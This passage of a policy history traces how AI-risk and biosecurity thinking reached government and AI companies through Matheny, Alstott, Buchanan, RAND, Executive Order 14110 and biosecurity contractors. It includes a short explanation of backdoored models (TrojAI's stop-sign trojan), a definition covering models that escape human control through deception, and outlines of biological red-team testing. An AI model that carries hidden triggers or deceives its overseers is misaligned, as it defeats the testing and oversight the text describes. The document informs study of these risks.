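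An earlier statement partly supports his 2023 recollection. While he was still director, he told The Cipher Brief that IARPA asked managers whether they would regret an invention they couldn't keep secret, and whether its misuse could be catastrophic. Both accounts come from him, so they don't independently confirm that he was responsible, but the earlier one establishes that the questions existed while he was in charge.

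Any IARPA director might have started asking about theft after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, and Matheny himself connected the questions with "an era of leaks". Leaks explain the questions about secrecy well enough, but they explain less well why managers were asked to consider building defenses first, or whether misuse would be a catastrophe. Matheny had been recommending built-in safeguards for gene synthesis since 2008. In the Statecraft interview he also spoke of "differential technology development", a version of a term that Nick Bostrom, founder of the Future of Humanity Institute, had introduced for advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

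Most likely, leaks made the questions welcome and Matheny supplied part of their content. If so, he brought something close to a biosecurity norm to an intelligence agency rather than an AI company, so the case fits neither of the two hypotheses. It's also unclear how much difference the questions made, since Matheny gave no example of a program that IARPA rejected or redesigned because of an answer.

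### CSET and the White House

Matheny founded CSET in 2019. He told Statecraft that it hired RAND staff and copied the style of RAND's reports, down to the font. He also spoke about the new center's approach to AI and national security at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to its lecture page. That talk brought ideas from national security to existential-risk researchers.

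The center was also a place where people could prepare for government. Matheny has consistently argued that hiring matters more than almost anything else an institution does. He quoted the line "personnel is policy" to Schneider in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*. He told Nesta that government needed a career track for people who understand both technology and policy, and he praised the Intergovernmental Personnel Act as a way to bring them in.

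He used that route in 2021, when the Biden White House gave him three posts at once. MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, listed them as deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, deputy director of OSTP for national security, and coordinator for technology and national security at the NSC. He then hired Buchanan from CSET on an IPA assignment.

Matheny had less success with the ideas he was best known for. His senior title at the White House evidently gave him less power to establish a practice than his research budget at IARPA had. After leaving, he said that if he could put forecasting anywhere in government, he would start by getting the NSC's main questions onto a forecasting platform, and that he would have "loved access to a tool like that" while he was there. He also said that the NSC had no permanent red team to anticipate China's responses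 to American actions. He had worked on forecasting for years at IARPA, with a budget and patient bosses, but he spent only about 15 months at the White House, among officials he described as short of sleep and with little time to read.

### RAND and the Anthropic trust

Matheny became RAND's sixth president on July 5, 2022 (RAND, 2022). The board quite likely chose him because of his record. "Folks pretty much knew what they were getting," Matheny told Schneider. The board would have known that he had published on extinction, run a research agency and founded a think tank.

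Some of RAND's practices resemble Matheny's earlier work. Its interviewers sometimes ask applicants, especially for jobs on long-term issues, how they think about compassion toward future generations who will live with a policy decision. The 2007 article had rested on the value of those people's lives. RAND also started a technology and security fellowship that let fellows choose how to spend about 80% of their time, and Matheny expected fellowships to help with hiring in AI and synthetic biology. But he didn't claim the interview question as his own, and RAND had been studying ways the world might end since the early nuclear age, when some of its staff declined a pension because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect it.

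When Matheny took over RAND, it had nearly 2,000 people and government officials already listened to its advice. Its staff later helped draft the 2023 executive order on AI. He said he was cautious about restructuring an organization that large, and the changes he described were mostly new fellowships and less bureaucracy.

Matheny briefly held a formal role at an AI company as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's five members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect some of the company's directors, a share due to become a majority within four years. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* named Matheny as one of the first five trustees, whom the board had picked after a year-long search for people with, among other qualities, a deep understanding of AI's risks. The company was therefore looking for someone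 who already thought as he did. He stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to a company statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He would have had little chance to change anything in those few months, because the trust was new and its powers were still phasing in.

### Jeff Alstott and TrojAI

Alstott worked at IARPA, the White House and RAND, as Matheny did, but came from academia. He did his doctorate on complex networks at Cambridge and later worked at MIT and elsewhere, according to SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a biography for a Singapore conference on AI. The biography lists published research in fields from animal behavior to technology forecasting, but not in AI risk or biosecurity. Joining IARPA was therefore not a crossover in the sense used here, and he may well have learned to think about dangerous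 technologies inside the intelligence community.

His IARPA portfolio covered both AI and biosecurity, according to the same biography. A December 2020 list of programs has three under his name: FOCUS (forecasting what would have happened in different circumstances), DIVA (analyzing video) and TrojAI. The biosecurity programs on the list are under other people's names, so his biosecurity work must have come at another time or taken another form.

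TrojAI funded research on finding trojans, which are hidden faults that an attacker plants in an AI system, before they cause harm. An attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a small yellow sticker to the training data and label them as speed-limit signs. The trained model would read ordinary stop signs correctly and pass normal tests, but misread any sign with the sticker. IARPA had a practical interest in this work because it was building on an algorithm whose data it didn't own. According to The Cipher Brief's *Seeking the Security Flaws in Booming Technologies*, IARPA justified the program by arguing that too few people were thinking about AI security.

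This is part of an AI-risk framing, in which a model can behave well in testing and badly later, so better tests are needed. The danger, however, comes from an enemy tampering with American software, which intelligence agencies have worried about for as long as they've had software. Alstott had the authority to run the program, but without an earlier paper or talk on the subject, there's no evidence that he brought the idea with him.

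Alstott then served as director for technology and national security at the NSC and as assistant director for technology competition and risks at OSTP. Aspen Security Forum's *Jeff Alstott* lists the NSC title but still describes him as a member of the intelligence community, which suggests he was on loan to the NSC.

Alstott made his clearest move from intelligence into an institution working on AI risk when he went to RAND as founding director of its Technology and Security Policy Center. RAND said the center studied how technologies such as AI and biotechnology change "the global competition and threat environment". On October 1, 2025, it merged with the Meselson Center, RAND's group on biological threats, to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology. Sella Nevo, who had spent years applying AI to humanitarian problems, was director of the new center by July 2026, when RAND interviewed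 him for *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026). By then Alstott was no longer among the leaders on RAND's *Staff* page, and he had already been running a National Science Foundation program on technology forecasting and on getting better returns from research spending.

That last job has a precedent at IARPA. Nextgov's *IARPA Leader Rethinks How to Get the Biggest Bang for Research Funds* (2017) reports that Matheny asked an audience to help him separate the effects of research funding from growth that would have happened anyway. If Alstott carried anything out of intelligence, his interest in forecasting technology is easier to trace there than any view about AI catastrophe.

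Alstott's career isn't an independent test of the hypothesis, either. Matheny also worked at all three institutions and led two of them. Alstott's biographies don't identify who recruited him, but Matheny hired Buchanan directly. If one well-placed person helped the others into their posts, the three careers are weaker evidence than they would be if each person had reached government separately.

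### Ben Buchanan's IPA assignment

Buchanan directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity before joining the Biden White House. In *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026), the Washington Examiner described records it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. According to those records, Matheny brought Buchanan in on an IPA assignment to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

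The reimbursement means the public paid for Buchanan's work, which the IPA doesn't require. CSET's main funder was Open Philanthropy, whose principal donor had also invested in Anthropic, but on this evidence the donor's money did not pay for Buchanan's time at the White House.

Critics still see a conflict of interest. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained to federal agencies that AI staff on such assignments were shaping policy to suit their organizations' funders. The Examiner added that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the Biden-era limits on exports of advanced chips to China, a policy Buchanan had helped create. The first of those limits dates from October 2022, more than two years before Anthropic's letter. A company can support an existing rule for many reasons, so its support is little evidence of who originally wanted the rule. The Examiner conceded that these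 ties don't mean CSET or its donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

The conflict-of-interest ban for IPA assignees would cover Georgetown's own financial interests, but not obviously the investments of a donor to one of its research centers. So Cruz could think the rules too narrow even if Buchanan followed all of them, as he says he did.

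Buchanan replied that he had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff" and that Congress had passed the act to bring technical academics into government. He pointed out that President Trump had used the same authority to hire AI experts. He also said that his work had always had two aims, keeping America ahead of China in AI and making AI systems "safe, secure, and trustworthy".

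Of the five conditions, Buchanan met those of position and timing. Semafor called him one of the key architects of the chip controls, which is some evidence of a personal link, though journalists often credit a policy to one person, and the Commerce Department had to write and enforce the rules. Given his job at CSET, he very likely had views on AI and China before 2021. His move was a small change, from a think tank that advised national security officials to an office full of them. Matheny, who had run that think tank, already knew his views, so this was close to a pure case of selection. If Buchanan had declined, Matheny would probably have looked for somebody with similar views, and CSET employed several such people.

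### Catastrophe, competition or both

All three treated AI as both a danger and a contest. Alstott's title at OSTP included both "competition" and "risks", and Buchanan stated both aims in one sentence. In 2018 Matheny called China the United States' strongest global competitor in AI. When he took over at RAND, his short list of priorities included making democracies more competitive and preventing technological disaster, according to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022).

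Matheny told Nesta that democracies make plenty of mistakes but are better at correcting them, so they tend to avoid disasters on the scale of China's Great Leap Forward, when tens of millions of people died because a few autocrats made terrible decisions. If he is right, the world is safer when democracies lead in powerful technologies, and someone could support competition with China out of fear of catastrophe.

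The two aims can also conflict. A country that is trying to stay ahead has a reason to skip tests that would slow it down, and its rivals may see a defensive program as a threat and speed up their own. Matheny knew this, since one of the questions IARPA added was how foreign intelligence might misread a program. He also told Nesta that he doubted ChatGPT and similar tools posed an existential risk, though they might make cyberweapons and perhaps bioweapons easier to build. He expected most of the danger to come from later systems.

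By the end of 2022, the competition framing had produced much more visible policy than the catastrophe framing. The chip controls limited what China could buy. They didn't require any American company to test a model or hold one back, as a policy based on AI risk would. Washington also knew about Chinese competition before CSET existed. By then, Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, in 2018, and appointed Matheny to it. The competition framing therefore fails the second condition, that the new institution lacked the idea, although Buchanan may still have influenced the design of the controls. The catastrophe framing was newer to government and would meet that condition more easily, but its main public traces up to 2022 are a passage in a research plan and a set of questions for program managers.

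## Former officials and the 2023 executive order on AI

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. Unlike the earlier chip controls, it put duties on American companies because their own models might be dangerous. RAND, which Matheny and Alstott had joined after leaving the White House, helped draft the order. The case is unusually well documented because Alstott had given the Senate a list of recommendations six weeks earlier, which can be compared with the order's text.

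### What section 4 required

Section 4 covers safety and security, and its main term is "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a model that is useful in many contexts and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). The definition gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control through deception.

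A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. Three days after the signing, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, explained that this was because anyone with a copy of a model can train the safeguards away, often for a few hundred dollars (CNAS, 2023).

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were building these models or intended to. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) and how they were protected, and report the results of red-team tests. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, those results had to include any from tests of whether the model made it easier for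 non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons. The order also listed tests of whether the model could find software vulnerabilities, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

The Commerce Department could decide which models and computers the order covered. Until it did, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its location and total computing power.

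The rules on synthetic DNA worked through federal research funding instead. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, which can screen each order by checking the sequence and the customer before filling it. OSTP had 180 days to write a framework encouraging suppliers to screen. Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had another 180 days to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. A supplier could still refuse to screen, but it would lose its federally funded customers.

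### The argument for RAND's influence

The argument that former officials changed federal policy through this order has four steps:

1. People who had left the White House for RAND gave the White House drafts of the order.
2. One of them made six recommendations to the Senate on September 19, 2023.
3. The order contains those recommendations.
4. Therefore, the former officials brought an AI-risk framing into national security policy.

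The evidence for the drafts comes mostly from a December 2023 Politico article, which Senator Ted Cruz summarized in a letter to Matheny on September 13, 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). By Cruz's account, Politico reported that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Alstott had introduced himself to the Senate as a senior information scientist at RAND, so Politico presumably meant him. Matheny had acknowledged a few days before the signing that RAND was helping with the draft. A RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

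RAND contributed to the order in all of these accounts, though they differ on how much. Cruz's letter is not independent of the Politico article, because he cited it for Matheny's statement, the spokesperson's reply and the drafts. He also wrongly described Matheny as a current trustee of Anthropic's trust, nine months after Matheny had stepped down, and treated section 4 of the order as a plan to control speech, although most of it concerns weapons, computing power and cybersecurity. Cruz himself added the claim that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony.

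Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail by September 27, 2024, and to name everyone who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. A full answer with the drafts attached could provide the conclusive evidence that the case lacks, or it could show that the White House discarded most of RAND's text.

Even if RAND's text survived, this would be closer to knowledge flowing back to a former employer. It would not be carrying in the strict sense, because Matheny and Alstott had left the White House, where the change took place. Their experience there presumably helped, since they knew how officials put a policy together and probably knew some of the people who would read a draft. But they could only propose wording, and serving officials decided whether to accept it. The case can still show whether former officials brought in an AI-risk framing, though by a different route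 from the one in the definition.

### The testimony and the order compared

Alstott (2023) made the six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, written testimony to a Senate homeland security subcommittee. Each is fairly specific, which makes Cruz's claim easy to check.

| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 did |
|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters, for example with over 10,000 advanced chips, must report them, secure them and check the identity of customers running very large computations | Owners had to report clusters above a higher threshold, with no duty to secure them. Identity checks covered only foreign customers of cloud companies, under rules that Commerce was to propose |
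| Developers of powerful models, perhaps those above 10²⁶ operations, must protect them from theft and leaks | Developers above 10²⁶ operations had to report what protections they used |
| Independent assessors review powerful models before training, during it and before release, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers had to report the results of red-team tests. Section 4 did not require independent review or create a power to hold a model back |
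| Government and companies get a safe harbor for sharing safety problems | Section 4 has no equivalent |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines must verify their customers | OSTP was to write a framework encouraging customer checks, backed by a condition on federal research funding |
| Synthetic genetic material above a threshold, for example 50 base pairs, must be screened for danger | The same framework and funding condition applied, but section 4 set no minimum length |

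Section 4 therefore covers five of the six subjects but adopts none of the recommendations in full. Cruz was roughly right about the topics but wrong about what the order did with them. Alstott wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, in which the government can refuse permission. Section 4 instead gave the government information from AI companies and encouraged DNA suppliers to screen.

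The order's threshold for clusters was also much higher than Alstott's. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ to 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Reaching the threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second would therefore take about 25,000 to 100,000 H100s, compared with the 10,000 chips in Alstott's example.

RAND could still be the source of the text. An executive order can only use powers that Congress has already granted. The reporting provision relies on the Defense Production Act, the provision on foreign cloud customers on emergency economic powers, and the DNA provision on the government's control of its own grants. A licensing system for AI models would probably have needed a new law, so if RAND had proposed one, White House lawyers might well have reduced it to a reporting rule. But the two documents would differ in the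 same way if officials had written a modest rule themselves and never considered RAND's version, so comparing them can't show which happened.

The most specific match between the testimony and the order is the number 10²⁶. Alstott described that threshold as several times larger than any previous AI system. Somebody who wanted a round number just above the biggest existing models would quite likely have picked it too, so the match is more than weak evidence of his influence but not conclusive. The testimony does not include the order's lower threshold for biological models or deception as a way for a model to escape human control, though deception is the part of the definition closest to what AI safety researchers worry about. Those passages came either from unpublished RAND papers or from somebody else.

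The dates also make it harder to argue that the testimony shaped the order. Biden signed the order only 41 days after Alstott testified, and an order that assigned work to so many departments must have been well under way by the time of the testimony. Alstott may have been telling senators what he had already suggested to the White House, or what he knew the White House already planned to do. In the second case, the resemblance would be real, but the planned order would have influenced the testimony.

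RAND had raised the concern before Alstott's testimony, which he presented as building on Matheny's. In April 2023 Matheny warned lawmakers that the use of large models to develop very capable cyber and biological weapons "poses grave risks", according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023). In September Alstott went further, saying that existing models could already help non-state actors carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. The order was more cautious. It required the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate whether AI could be misused in this way and commissioned a National Academies study of how AI might increase biosecurity risks. The decision to order two studies suggests that officials had not simply adopted RAND's view.

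### What was there already

Several parts of section 4 fail the second condition for carrying, because the government already had the idea.

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test whether their models could lower the barriers to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, use tools and control physical systems, or replicate themselves. The order's interim list of tests has nearly the same items in the same sequence. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. Whoever drafted the reporting rule could have worked from this White House text, which was three months old, so the September testimony is not needed to explain the list. RAND may also have influenced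 the July commitments, but showing that would require separate evidence.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces federal guidance on DNA screening to 2010, when the government issued it as a voluntary best practice. Industry turned the guidance into standards and updated them in 2017, and the government revised its own version in 2023. Executive Order 14110 then made screening a condition of research funding. Matheny had held the idea since 2008, but by 2023 it had been in federal guidance for 13 years.

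The order made screening, which had stayed voluntary through three presidencies, a condition of funding. It also gave a new reason for screening, that AI could substantially increase the risk of misuse. Alstott is a plausible candidate for the person who saw that a biosecurity rule belonged in an AI order, since he had covered both subjects at IARPA and discussed both in the same testimony, but he was not the only one making the connection.

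Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, chaired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity contractor. In a statement for a Senate forum in December, Casagrande (2023) said Gryphon had been working with the developers of leading language models since February 2023. It had red-teamed the models, designed tests and run controlled experiments. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes him briefing White House officials with a box of a dozen test tubes. The tubes held ingredients that an AI chatbot had told him about and that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly. If that briefing took place before October 2023, the White House had heard the biological argument from someone outside RAND by then. Either way, the AI companies had been hearing it from Gryphon for months before the July commitments.

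The rules on computing power are the part of the order that RAND most likely influenced. The July commitments contained no duty to report large clusters and no threshold in training operations. Alstott recommended both, and one of his numbers matches the order's. Politico's sources said he and his colleagues were involved in drafting that section. It is reasonable to infer that RAND shaped these rules. A dated RAND draft would strengthen that inference, and evidence that another adviser proposed the same threshold first would weaken it.

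### The biological provisions after 2025

OSTP finished its screening framework on April 29, 2024. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presented it as a way to manage the risks of AI so that synthetic biology could benefit from it. As ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains, it covered purchases of synthetic DNA and of benchtop machines that make it. (ASPR is the federal health department's office for preparedness and response.)

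President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to end the measures Biden had adopted to regulate advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The reporting rules ended, including the low threshold for biological models. Evo 2, a biological model released that February, used 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations in training, more than 20 times that threshold.

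On May 5, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework for DNA screening. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* describes the order as countermanding the earlier funding requirements, while *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, published by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, describes it as renewing them. Both descriptions are defensible, because the order kept the principle that federal grantees should buy screened DNA but left them without settled rules for doing so.

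The AI Action Plan of July 2025 repeated the principle and made it stricter. Institutions that received federal research funding would have to use suppliers that screened sequences and verified customers. The government would enforce this instead of relying on suppliers to vouch for themselves. The plan also called for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. Hopkins explains that the 2024 framework had not fully dealt with buyers who split a dangerous order among several companies.

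The replacement framework was very late. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) noted that more than 400 days had passed and asked OSTP whether a new framework existed. In July the administration finished another part of the same order, a 12-page policy ending federal support for research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) connects that policy to AI in its headline, but the order mainly targeted risky laboratory work.

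The new screening policy came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline. Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan describe it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Suppliers to federal grantees must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, using software that NIST has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, apart from limited offline use. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and still doesn't cover private buyers.

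This policy is much closer to Alstott's recommendations on DNA than Biden's order was. Like them, it includes customer checks, coverage of benchtop machines, a centrally maintained list of dangerous sequences and almost exactly the same minimum length. Yet it came from the administration that revoked the order he had helped with. RAND may have influenced this policy too, but the resemblance is weak evidence of that. Cruz's case against RAND in 2024 relied heavily on a looser resemblance.

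By Cruz's method, others could also take credit for the later federal provisions. Johns Hopkins lists the Action Plan's screening requirement among its center's main recommendations. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, points to the Securing Gene Synthesis Act as the first proposal for mandatory standards, and to a letter in which five Republicans and five Democrats urged the White House to adopt them.

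### What survival says about responsibility

Screening lasted because by 2025 it had many supporters. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes its momentum to national security concerns in both parties, biosecurity incidents, and an industry that supports binding rules. The industry has a commercial reason to support them, since suppliers that screen compete with suppliers that save money by not screening. In June 2026, American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

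With that much support, the rule no longer depended on anyone who had worked on it in 2023, though it may have at the start. Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace a framework that existed only because Biden's order had called for one. Without Biden's order, screening might have remained voluntary until 2025 or later. A gain of 18 months or more would be a real difference, and RAND could deserve part of the credit for it. But the rule's survival after 2025 can't show who brought it about in 2023, because a popular rule will outlast its author whether or not the author was indispensable.

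The rules on computing power, where RAND's influence is most likely, had fewer defenders than the rules on DNA screening, and they ended when the order was revoked. This may be because they owed more to particular people. It may equally be for the simpler reason that AI companies disliked having to report and DNA companies wanted their competitors to screen.

Some of the order's approach to AI models has since returned. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that certain tasks in Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, resemble ones in Biden's. The newer order expands voluntary national security oversight of advanced models but does not introduce licensing. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the administration's change of mind to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at exploiting software flaws that the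 White House opposed giving more companies access to it. On that account, the administration began to treat AI as a risk because of what a model could do, and did not need a former official to suggest the idea. The models of 2023 were far weaker, so officials then had to rely more on people who could tell them what to expect.

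## Biosecurity specialists in AI companies

AI companies get biosecurity expertise by hiring people, by paying outside firms such as Gryphon Scientific and SecureBio to write and grade tests, and by appointing trustees and advisers, who mostly come from national security. The work differs a great deal between these roles, though news of any of them can sound as if a weapons expert has joined the company. An employee may spend years on one safeguard, a contractor delivers a test and leaves the client to act on the result, and a trustee of Anthropic helps choose the company's board.

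### Contractors

Anthropic sought outside help with biological testing early on. Casagrande, Gryphon's chair, wrote that the company had approached his firm to red-team its models. In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that testing in such specialized areas takes "intensive investments of time and subject matter expertise".

Gryphon gave the work to people with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology. They wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon, and asked each one at least ten times because a model's answers can vary. Gryphon also tested versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier. Those versions did significantly worse, so Casagrande expected later models to make fewer mistakes.

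Anthropic then went back to Gryphon to find out which kinds of biological misuse it should train its models not to help with. Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts, who contributed without joining Anthropic. Their list went well beyond weapons and included disrupting laboratories that study dangerous pathogens and reconstructing what editors had cut from sensitive scientific papers.

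Gryphon did even more of the work on one OpenAI experiment. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an *uplift trial*, an experiment comparing how well people do a hazard-relevant task with and without AI help. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on five written tasks, half of each group with GPT-4 and the internet and half with the internet alone. Gryphon designed the tasks and grading rubrics, trained the participants to handle sensitive information, and supplied the expert who scored the answers without knowing which came from people using GPT-4. Casagrande is one of the study's 13 authors.

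GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI said it was not yet clear how large an increase would be dangerous. Gryphon had done much to decide how OpenAI measured the risk, but how much risk should hold back a model was still undecided.

Outside experts have also worked on safeguards. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, biology and security specialists helped OpenAI identify how someone might misuse its models. The company concluded that making a weapon would take weeks or months of exchanges with an AI system, so it focused on detecting suspicious patterns of use over long periods. SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* describes work with model developers on ways to reduce a model's dangerous knowledge.

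AI companies still used contractors in 2026, although they employed more biologists by then. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science together developed long virology tasks to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to an online summary of the model's safety evaluations titled *SecureBio*.

The contractors kept their jobs, so none of this was a career move. They may still have brought biosecurity norms into the companies. But Anthropic already wanted biological tests, since its request came before Gryphon's questions, so Gryphon deserves more credit for the content of the tests than for the decision to have them.

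### Employees and a biosecurity adviser

Jonas Sandbrink has the clearest career path from biosecurity to an AI company. According to his European Leadership Network biography, he worked on catastrophic biological risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, held a biosecurity fellowship at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and consulted for NTI's biological program. He was also a biological security adviser at the UK Cabinet Office and a biosecurity adviser for Google DeepMind.

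The biography doesn't date the government and DeepMind posts, and "adviser" could mean anything from a full-time job to occasional calls. Sandbrink probably held relevant views before he advised DeepMind, but this record isn't enough to test the timing or connect him to a particular rule. Matheny had also spent time at the Oxford institute and the Hopkins center's forerunner, so the two men came partly from the same small community. If both took similar ideas into their later jobs, that community might be the shared source.

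Google DeepMind's *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) describes a time when discussions of AI and biosecurity were rare and often involved only "a handful of individuals". A single adviser probably had more influence then. By 2024 the company was consulting a broad group of experts about AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting the structure of biological molecules. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) reported more than 15 partnerships over the previous year with government bodies, biosecurity organizations and research groups.

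Sandbrink's ideas also reached OpenAI through his published work, without his working there. OpenAI's GPT-4 study cited a 2023 paper of his, and one by other researchers, for the distinction between AI that gives more people access to known threats and AI that helps create new ones. OpenAI decided to test for the former.

Logan Graham, the person at Anthropic with the best-documented control over biological testing, came from machine learning. He began leading the Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for severe dangers, in November 2022, according to his CV for a December 2025 House hearing. Graham (2025) says he "designed, directed, and built" the first system for testing whether the most advanced models might present national security risks. He built a team of 15 researchers and directed dozens of outside contractors.

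Before that, Graham spent two years as a special adviser to the prime minister in Downing Street. He was the lead adviser on AI and oversaw several national strategies, including those on biosecurity and on AI in defense. He had a doctorate in machine learning and had built models of genomic data at X, Google's research lab, but he had not made a career in biosecurity. He had co-written a 2020 paper on how AI developers could make their claims verifiable, so his interest in checking AI systems predated both jobs. Very likely he brought the commitment to testing and some familiarity with government, while Gryphon's virologists supplied most of the early biology.

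The other senior people at Anthropic whose government careers are public came from security policy. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, was previously a senior fellow at CSET and coordinator for technology and national security at the NSC, according to USCC's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026). Matheny had held the same NSC title. Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* includes advanced biotechnologies in Chhabra's White House work from 2021 to 2025, but only as one of several fields of competition with China. SCAI's *Michael Sellitto* lists Sellitto as Anthropic's head of geopolitics and security. He worked on cybersecurity policy at the NSC from 2015 to 2018.

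Lucy Lim came to DeepMind from defense rather than biology. Before joining its frontier safety and governance team, Lim advised the office of NATO's chief scientist on emerging technologies and worked in Britain's Ministry of Defence, according to INSA's *Lucy Lim*.

OpenAI is the hardest of the three companies to document, because its best-documented biosecurity specialist, Casagrande, was a contractor, and the employees whose government careers are public worked on subjects other than biosecurity. SERC's *Morgan Dwyer Biography* (2025) describes OpenAI's head of policy operations as a former White House, Commerce and Defense official who had helped run the program to build semiconductor factories in the United States. In June 2026 the company hired Dean Ball to lead a new policy team. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) calls Ball the architect of Trump's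 AI Action Plan. The plan includes provisions on DNA screening, but that is not enough to classify him as a biosecurity specialist.

The public record probably understates how many biologists these companies employ. Companies announce hires who will meet officials and reporters, while staff who test how much information about pathogens a model can provide have less need of publicity and good reasons to avoid it. Any count based on publicly named hires will therefore overrepresent policy staff, who are the least likely to have written a biological test.

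### Trustees and advisers

Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar both joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, on which Matheny had briefly served. Fontaine runs CNAS, the defense think tank, and has worked at the NSC, in the State Department and in Congress. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it emphasized geopolitics and democratic leadership in AI and did not mention biological weapons. Trustees could affect biological safety by choosing directors or advising management, but their job does not include writing tests.

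Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026 and later left the trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, according to Anthropic. He had been a California Supreme Court justice, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a member of the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, and he had co-chaired a task force on nuclear proliferation. As a trustee he was supposed to be independent of the company's financial interests, but he now leads its dealings with governments. His security experience is mostly in law, intelligence and nuclear policy, so it would be hard to count either job as a biosecurity appointment.

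Anthropic also has a council of national security advisers. Its members include Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration in the first Trump administration, according to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, as senior counselor for national security modernization. He is to advise on using AI to strengthen national security and cybersecurity, and to help the company's teams understand what security institutions need. Such advisers may bring security customers' concerns into the companies more readily than they bring biosecurity norms.

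### What the companies advertised for

Job advertisements from 2025 and 2026 provide some details missing from the biographies. Anthropic wanted biologists who could program. In a 2025 advertisement, *Research/Engineer Scientist, CBRN (Bio/Chem)*, it sought experience with dangerous pathogens, high-containment laboratories and government biodefense programs, and familiarity with the Biological Weapons Convention. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The scientist would build tests and classifiers, which are programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material.

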